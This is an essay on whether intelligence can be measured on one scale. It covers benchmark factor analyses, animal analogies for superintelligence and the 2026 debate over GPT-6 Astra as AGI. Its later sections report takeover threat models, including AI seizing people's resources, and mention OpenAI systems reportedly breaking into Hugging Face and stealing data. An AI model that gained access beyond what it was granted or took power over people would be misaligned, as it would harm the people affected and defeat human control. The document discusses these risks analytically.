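*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, makes the most detailed case against a single scale. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They object to treating "human level" as a point on that line for three reasons.

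People revise the standard for intelligence when machines reach it. They once considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect, but stopped after computers mastered it.

The mark is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Someone could divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, score a system on every type and combine the scores, perhaps with a penalty for serious gaps. This "Model X" might rate the system's intelligence at 3.56, but according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. For example, GPT-5's published total on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues is 57%, but other reasonable ways of grouping or combining nearly the same results give anything from 24% to 61%.

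Finally, using humans as the standard is arguably arbitrary, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. People read slowly, lose skills they don't practise and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A standard based on human abilities gives these weaknesses little weight only because everyone who sets it shares them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a better standard would not be enough, because there may be no single thing for it to measure. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. This ability does not obviously belong in the same category as solving word puzzles, but leaving it out of intelligence would exclude a large part of what human minds do. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter weight environments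 by their simplicity, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that no weighting of goals and environments is privileged, so intelligence has many dimensions and there is no correct way to add them up.

Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and failures in patterns that people don't expect. For example, some image classifiers mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. A 2019 study found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, though critics had taken such errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither one absurd mistake nor one excellent IQ score shows how much general ability an AI has.

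This argument depends on how strongly the dimensions of intelligence are correlated, which is a statistical question rather than a philosophical one. According to the argument, a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If the correlations were strong, Model X and Model Y would produce mostly the same rankings, and the choice between them would matter much less.

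### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two well-known AI researchers publicly disagreed over whether even human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are specialists who have the illusion of being general. He said that "we suck" at chess, for example, because human memory is too small to search through enough possible moves.

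Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program, and said such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

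LeCun set out his side of the dispute two months later in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, who it says is good at chess only by human standards.

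Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of his reply. A chess program might take ten billion elementary steps to choose a move. A person could find the same move by following those steps with pencil and paper, but at one step a second this would take more than 300 years. Even a cheap laptop could run any program if it had unlimited memory, but that wouldn't make it generally intelligent. The invention of chess is better evidence, because people did it within their actual limits.

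However, LeCun's objection applies more to the word "general" than to the targets that companies set. An AI that could do everything people can do would be just as useful, or as dangerous, even if people turned out to be specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own target, an AI that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in human skills. This target still uses people as the reference group, and somebody has to decide what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. Learning time has a true zero, but one system might learn Greek faster and another might learn to drive faster, so the tasks would have to be weighted here too.

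### Better at everything

A system that is better than people at everything can be called superior without ranking intelligence on a single scale. LeCun seems to accept this. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar position in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No", but say there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees and that another could open between AI and people.

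The reply is sound as far as it goes. If one system has a higher score than another on every task, it also has a higher weighted average, whatever positive weights anyone chooses. Here are invented scores out of 100 for a person and three AI systems:

| Task | Person | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 50 | 60 | 90 | 95 |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 50 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
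| Planning journeys | 50 | 70 | 85 | 30 |

Alder beats the person on every task and Birch beats Alder on every task, so their order is the same however the tasks are weighted. But which gap is larger depends on the weights. With equal weights, Alder scores 23 points above the person and Birch scores 17 points above Alder. If contracts count for 60% and the other tasks for 20% each, the gaps are 18 and 22 points.

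Cedar's rank depends on how the tasks are weighted. It comes first if planning counts for 5% and the other two tasks share the rest equally, but last, behind the person, if planning counts for 80% and the others for 10% each. Present AI systems have similarly uneven abilities, so the argument doesn't yet provide a way to rank them against people.

Superiority at every task is also a very strict test. An AI with a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 1,000 tasks would win all 1,000 about once in 23,000 tries, if the results were independent. Definitions of superintelligence therefore tend to require superiority at "virtually all" tasks. But applying that standard means counting tasks, which gives each one the same weight, so splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames would triple the weight of chess.

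Under the usual definition, superintelligence must also "greatly" exceed people, and a ranking can't establish this because it doesn't measure the size of the gap. A developer could instead state a separate margin for each task, such as 500 rating points in chess and half as many missed tumors in radiology. That target would be clear, but it wouldn't include a single number for how much more intelligent the AI is.

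Writers disagree about whether any system will be better than people at everything. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything will lose to specialized ones. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a general system can lose to specialized machines and still beat people, as a general AI would at chess if its rating fell between those of the best person and the best program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture. They don't show that AI's weakest ability must stay below human level, though a different architecture does make its abilities likely to be uneven.

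Whether a single scale works also depends on how long AI remains better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If AI went from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years, a single scale would fairly summarize the long-run trend, though it would misdescribe most of the systems built in between.

### The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists have a statistical reason for giving people a single score. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship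 between them.)

Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test. In the simplest version, where every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, a person's standardized score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = √*r* × *g* + √(1 − *r*) × *e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. Two tests have only *g* in common, so their correlation is √*r* × √*r* = *r*. The factor also explains a share *r* of the variance, which is a measure of how much people's scores differ. Correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 would therefore give a general factor that explains 45% to 50% of the variance. The figure from real tests, whose correlations vary, is usually 40% to 50%. More than half of the differences in people's scores come from something else, so *g* summarizes a person's abilities without determining them.

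Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of *g*. The first, the statistical pattern, is well established, since general factors from different collections of tests correlate above 0.95. The second, a single mental capacity that causes the pattern, remains a theory.

Scores on different mental tests can correlate without a general capacity behind them. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests may draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes. Suppose the mind has 1,000 unrelated processes of equal importance and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, roughly the figure for real tests, even though this imaginary mind has no general capacity. Another theory is that abilities help one another to develop, as reading helps a child to learn history.

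### One factor in AI models

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers. Ilić and Gignac used the largest sample, 591 language models, and found an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests, well above the human figure. Krakauer also found one dominant factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

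| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Typical studies of people | – | – | 40–50% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Krakauer's and Zhu's come from a related method, principal component analysis, which gives higher figures when there are few tests. With five tests, the largest component explains at least 20% of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. Zhu and the neuropsychological study also took their scores from the same source, the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they aren't independent confirmations. Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model at different settings.

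Part of the AI factor is progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on almost any test, which makes scores on all the tests correlate. Krakauer removed this trend by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The largest component's share then fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu warns against treating this half as noise, because later models really are better.

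The tests also overlap more than the tests psychologists give people. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, and their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. AI developers also train their models on much of the same text and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The neuropsychological study interprets the strong factor it found as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

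The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three across 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists these as language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. Zhu cites another study, of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, that found eight. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a borderline second one. The second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, represents being good at working as an agent but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

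Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this, and Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 still has one dominant factor. But when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one with the best-performing methods.

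### What a common factor can support

A strong common factor largely answers the Model Y objection when the comparison is between AI models. The average correlation between two of Zhu's benchmarks is 0.79. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, a model's average on any six benchmarks would correlate with its average on the other six at

6 × 0.79 / (1 + 5 × 0.79) ≈ 0.96.

Two people who chose completely different benchmarks would then rank the models in nearly the same order. This is a good reason to publish a single index such as Epoch AI's, and to expect a model with a high score to do well on a similar benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

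The factor supports much less than that about intelligence in general. Correlations depend only on differences between models, so they don't reveal what all the models are bad at. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on one test would leave its correlations with other tests unchanged. A test on which every model scores zero drops out of the analysis because it has no variance. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a factor analysis of models like these would not show this weakness.

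A factor score has no true zero either, because statisticians set the average to zero by convention. It can still rank models. Even Lewis, who objects to interpreting the size of the gaps between capability scores, accepts that the scores can put models in roughly the right order.

A factor found among AI models doesn't place people on the same scale. Taller dogs tend to be heavier, and longer snakes tend to be heavier, so each group can sensibly be ranked by size. But whether a four-metre python is bigger than a Great Dane depends on whether size means length or weight. Similarly, one factor can rank people and another can rank AI models without any single factor ranking both.

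*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) adds human scores to Epoch AI's index. It reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can reproduce both results, so the lab switched to four separate skills, which predicted left-out scores far better than one did.

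On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group, including committees of experts. They scored 95% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts in the field and 22% for skilled non-specialists, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed average people but were behind experts. These results are from late August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which has since used fewer actions than human solvers on a newer set of puzzles.

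The four-skill version is weakly supported, because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and that a committee is at least as good as each of its members, though it did not assume how much better. Even so, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

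## Arguments that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to animals

People who doubt that intelligence has a single scale still tend to agree that humans are more capable than gorillas or ants. Many writers therefore compare how far AI might surpass humans to how far humans surpass a particular animal.

### From mice to pets

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++", his term for superintelligence, for AI that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

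Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, focuses more on who would be in charge. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* described the "gorilla problem", which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance around ten million years ago, and the species with the bigger brain came to dominate the world. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the argument without the gorilla comparison. It argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that because people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves.

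People use other animals to make different arguments. Russell said in September 2026 that chimpanzees can't understand how humans might make them extinct, because they can't comprehend things like nuclear weapons. People might likewise fail to understand the danger from a superintelligence until it was too late, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. People usually bring up ants to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them, arguing that humans don't trade with ants.

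People also use animal comparisons to reassure rather than warn. When Masayoshi Son repeated his goldfish comparison to South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, he said that "we become fish". He then compared people to pets, which their owners try to keep happy, and added that superintelligence doesn't eat protein, so it has no need to eat anyone. Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now", according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, once said he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls this a warning in its headline, but the article interprets it as a picture of companionship and mutual respect.

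Whichever animal it uses, the argument makes three claims:

1. AI will be as far ahead of humans in ability as humans are ahead of the animal.
2. A lead that large will give AI power over humans.
3. AI will use its power as humans use theirs over the animal.

### Whether AI's lead could be that large

Russell thinks AI could surpass humans even though its intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program can plan but not remember. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* also answers Kevin Kelly, who considers "smarter than humans" meaningless. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too, but that wouldn't protect chimpanzees from humans.

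The evidence about memory is weaker than Russell suggests. In a 2007 experiment, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu then touched their positions in the right order about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as university students. But people who practised the task later caught up. Russell's answer doesn't depend on this example, since a dog's sense of smell would also show that one species can dominate another without being better at everything.

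The main version of Chalmers's argument relies on a measure of intelligence. If each generation of AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be over 100 times as intelligent as the first AI, and Chalmers suggests 100 times the human level as a possible threshold for superintelligence. But he also considers diminishing returns. If a 10% gain made possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He also admits that rescaling the measure, for example by taking logarithms, could make the argument fail. Using the gap between mice and humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem, because we can only say that one gap is at least as large as another if we have a scale on which differences have meaning, and nobody has one that covers mice, people and AI.

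The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything could be as far above humans as humans are above animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He argues that chimpanzees lack this ability and that there is no higher level of understanding to reach. A machine might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to do the same.

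"In principle" assumes as much memory and time as the job requires. Suppose the shortest explanation of a machine's plan filled ten million pages. Reading it at two minutes a page, as a full-time job, would take about 167 years, and the reader would have forgotten most of it by the end. Deutsch could answer that people might summarize the plan or build tools to analyze it, but they would have to finish before the machine acted, and Russell warned about understanding the danger too late. Deutsch's argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers, who stipulates that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence, so a machine that only thought faster than people could be very dangerous without being AI++.

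Another objection is that people overestimate how much more intelligent an individual human is than a chimpanzee. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe much of their success to knowledge accumulated over many generations. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but didn't know all the steps needed to make it safe to eat.

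Experiments with young children also support Henrich. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. On problems about space, quantity and cause, each group was right about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children were right about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about half as often. Human adults would have done much better on the physical problems, but they have had many years of teaching.

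If culture explains most of the human lead, a machine with a somewhat better brain than ours would not automatically be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and spent most of that time as thinly scattered foragers. People can also learn from an AI's discoveries in a way that chimpanzees can't learn from ours.

But an AI would not have to build a culture from nothing, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written. Copies of an AI could also pass on what they learn much faster than a human teacher can. If being better at learning from others was enough to put humans so far ahead of the other apes, an AI that is even better at it might end up far ahead of humans.

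AI's lead over humans may come mainly from computers' much greater speed, memory and capacity to take in data. Russell expects these advantages to put AI far ahead of humans in many areas by the time it is general. A commenter in the forum thread *Why do people think humans are stupid* can write software and do linear algebra but knows almost nothing about chemistry, law, geology and many other fields, and can work on only one task at a time instead of millions. Other people know most of those fields, so AI would outclass humanity as a whole much less than it would any one person.

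An AI of this kind would resemble a huge organization more than a new species. No single person knows as much as a large government department or works as fast, but most people can understand its letters. OpenAI's system recently produced hundreds of mathematical results within a few days, as Russell points out in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. No mathematician could match that pace, but mathematicians can study and use the solutions, whereas no chimpanzee could understand a reactor design. AI could therefore become enormously faster than people, but there is little evidence so far that it will have ideas people could never understand.

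### Whether a lead in ability brings power

Nick Bostrom told the US broadcaster NPR in 2015 that intelligence gives humans their power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the example illustrates helplessness without establishing which abilities would cause it. He writes that anyone who makes the argument must explain what the machine can do and how this would give it power over people who may oppose it.

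Chalmers also leaves this open. He lists taking over the world, doing science and being happy among the capacities people care about, and says it is a substantive question whether any of them would increase with an AI's ability to design better AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but technology has enormously increased human power. They see AI as another technology that can increase people's power, if people limit what AI systems may do unsupervised. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think trained people are already close to the limit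 of what is possible.

Intelligence and power do differ, but the history of technology doesn't make intelligence unimportant. Chimpanzees had as much time as humans to develop technology and did not invent the plough. How reassuring the distinction is depends on whether people will limit what AI can do. Russell told NDTV that people are giving AI systems control of physical resources, such as chemical factories and biosynthesis laboratories, and will probably give them vast numbers of robots. An AI doesn't need to be very persuasive to get control of a factory if the owner connects it voluntarily. He also mentioned OpenAI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face, and stole information, so AI can sometimes get access that nobody meant to give it.

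François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that what a mind can do depends on its body and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even keep the octopus alive. He wrote that most human intelligence is in civilization, including its books, tools and institutions, rather than in brains. He also pointed out that few of the millions of people with very high IQs have unusual influence.

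The point about IQ covers only differences between people, and a clever person's rivals are often nearly as clever. An AI's surroundings would also suit it much better than an octopus's body suits a human brain, because companies connect AI to the same computers, markets and laboratories that make people powerful. Chollet's argument applies best to an isolated machine, which might have no power however intelligent it was, but few companies want to build one because it would be hard to sell.

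Clever plans can also fail because they depend on other people. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* gives the example of Vladimir Putin, whose military failures came partly from needing others to do what he wanted. An AI that works through people would have the same problem. Working through copies of itself would reduce it, unless the copies made the same mistakes.

Dario Amodei makes a more general case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which suggests asking how much each increase in intelligence adds to what can be achieved. Cells take time to grow, experiments produce limited data, and laws and habits slow progress. Some systems are also chaotic, so better reasoning barely improves predictions. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the weather 1,000 times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error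 by 1,024. Amodei guesses that even a datacenter full of fast copies of a powerful AI could speed up progress in biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

These limits matter less in a conflict, where the outcome depends on one side's lead over the other. Humans can't forecast the weather a month ahead either, but this hasn't protected gorillas from them. Amodei himself expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time.

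Animals also provide evidence that a huge lead in intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Australia has spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to eradicate the red imported fire ants found near Brisbane in 2001, but the ants are still there. They survive because they are small, numerous and quick to breed. Humans are more like gorillas, which are large, slow to breed and easy to find, but unlike either animal, humans can anticipate an attack and organize against it.

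One group can also gain power over another without being more intelligent. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, although thousands of Atahualpa's followers were nearby. The Spaniards were not a more intelligent species, but they had steel weapons, horses and surprise, and they arrived just after a civil war. An AI could likewise be dangerous well before it surpassed people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice. Whether it was dangerous would depend on its particular abilities, what it could get access to and how well people had prepared, and the animal analogy doesn't help assess any of these.

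### Whether AI would treat people as people treat animals

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, took the remark about ants literally. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests off crops or mending small cracks. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might work for $5. Judging by how fast one species strips a carcass, they could carry off about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to keep a small cafeteria floor clean. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

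In her view, people don't trade with ants because neither side can tell the other what it wants. If people could tell ants to leave the house or die, and the ants understood, both would be better off. An ant may not even remember a promise it made five minutes ago. AI and people can already communicate, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't apply between them.

An economist might add that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can manage one report or one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. If the AI buys a meal from the person for five reports, the AI ends up five reports ahead and the person four.

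But the principle of comparative advantage only compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a powerful AI could also take the person's resources. If the AI could use the person's land and energy supply to write 50 more reports an hour, it would gain ten times as much by taking them as by trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a historical example from Yudkowsky. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. As the title suggests, being useful did not protect horses once there was a better machine. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

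Communication may also not be worthwhile, even when it is possible. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, whereas ants can still do things people can't. She thinks this may happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so people could remain useful in a few niches for some time.

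The disagreement over trade therefore depends partly on how powerful AI would be. Grace's point would be strong if people could stop an AI from seizing their property, because trade would then be its best option. Otherwise, people could still talk to the AI and offer a trade, but it wouldn't have to accept. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but that trade gives no extra security to people who have none.

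An AI that could take everything might still choose not to, depending on its goals. People treat similarly intelligent animals very differently. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, but many people who would never eat a dog eat pork. The size of the gap in ability can't explain this difference, so it can't predict how an AI would treat people either.

Son's remark about protein rules out only one motive for harming people. People have harmed gorillas mostly by hunting them and clearing their forests, and clearing a forest for farmland requires no hostility towards the gorillas in it. An AI seeking land or energy could harm people in the same way. Life as a pet is also an odd future for Son to offer a president as good news. Even a happy dog's owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and, often, when it dies, and breeders spent many generations making dogs suit their owners.

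Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, suspects that people are projecting their own habits of dominance onto machines. Unlike AI, humans evolved amid scarcity and competition. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people as a mother cares about her child. The gap in ability between mother and child is as large as in many of the animal comparisons, but the outcome is far better. However, evolution gave mothers those instincts, and nobody yet knows how to build them reliably into a machine.

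Russell thinks a very capable AI could do great harm without any urge to dominate, by pursuing a goal that people had described badly. In November 2026 he added that AI might also acquire human motives, because developers now train it to imitate people. The people who wrote the training data wanted to stay alive and gain power, he says in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, and an imitator is likely to pick up the same objectives. By the same reasoning, an AI might also pick up kindness, since people write about that too. Imitation makes comparisons with human behavior more relevant than they were for earlier kinds of AI, but humans both harm and protect animals, so the comparison doesn't settle how an AI would treat humans.

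### What the analogy can still illustrate

The analogy is weakest as a prediction of how AI would treat people, because humans protect some animals, eat others and ignore most. It is more plausible as a claim about ability, if it means that AI would far exceed humans in speed, memory and number of copies, not that it would have thoughts no human could ever follow. Such a lead could give AI power, but only if it also had the right skills and enough access to the world.

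The analogy is more useful for illustrating dependence. About 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa in 1981, and about 600 did by 2016. Hunting and forest loss had made them rare, and conservation then helped them recover. In both periods, their future depended largely on human decisions they could not influence. People would depend on AI in the same way under both Son's comparison to pets and Russell's comparison to gorillas, though Son expects kinder decisions. Anyone who finds the pet comparison reassuring is still accepting that people would no longer be in control.

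Gorillas also had no control over how humans evolved, since their ancestors gave rise to the human lineage by chance. People are building AI on purpose, and can test it, change its goals or decide not to build it. Russell uses the gorilla problem to argue that people should redesign AI before it becomes more powerful than they are.

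## How the chosen level changes verdicts and forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within about a week, some people had called it AGI, others barely AGI, and others not AGI, although they could all see the same published results. They disagreed mostly because they were using different target levels. Forecasters' dates for AGI vary for the same reason, but also because forecasters disagree about when a given level will be reached.

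### The September 2026 announcements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. He said OpenAI had once imagined a moment when everyone would agree that AGI existed, but no such moment had come. The closest he came to a definition was a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs.

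In March, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. On September 6, he posted "AGI has arrived" without mentioning that definition. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times that Huang had declared AGI. NVIDIA made the chips that trained Astra.

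Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

Because there is no generally accepted test for AGI, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. For some of the older ones, such as Alan Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. OpenAI's published results for Astra include none with robots.

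### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores differ because ARC Prize connected the model to the games through two pieces of software, known as harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long sessions.

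| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

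Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people play. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in about two months.

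The reference group for ARC-AGI-3 is about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and Astra with the adapter needed fewer on 96% of levels. Because the baseline excludes people who failed the level, it is probably somewhat stricter than the median of everyone who tried. Astra therefore beats typical people at this kind of task, but the result doesn't compare it with experts.

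ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few such failures would hardly affect an average score, but they could disqualify Astra under Shane Legg's definition, which requires an AGI to do what people can typically do.

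Other developers soon caught up. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. Anyone who treats a near-perfect score as proof of AGI would have to say all three companies have built it.

### Office and professional work

Astra's results are weaker on tests that resemble office work. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model.

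| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
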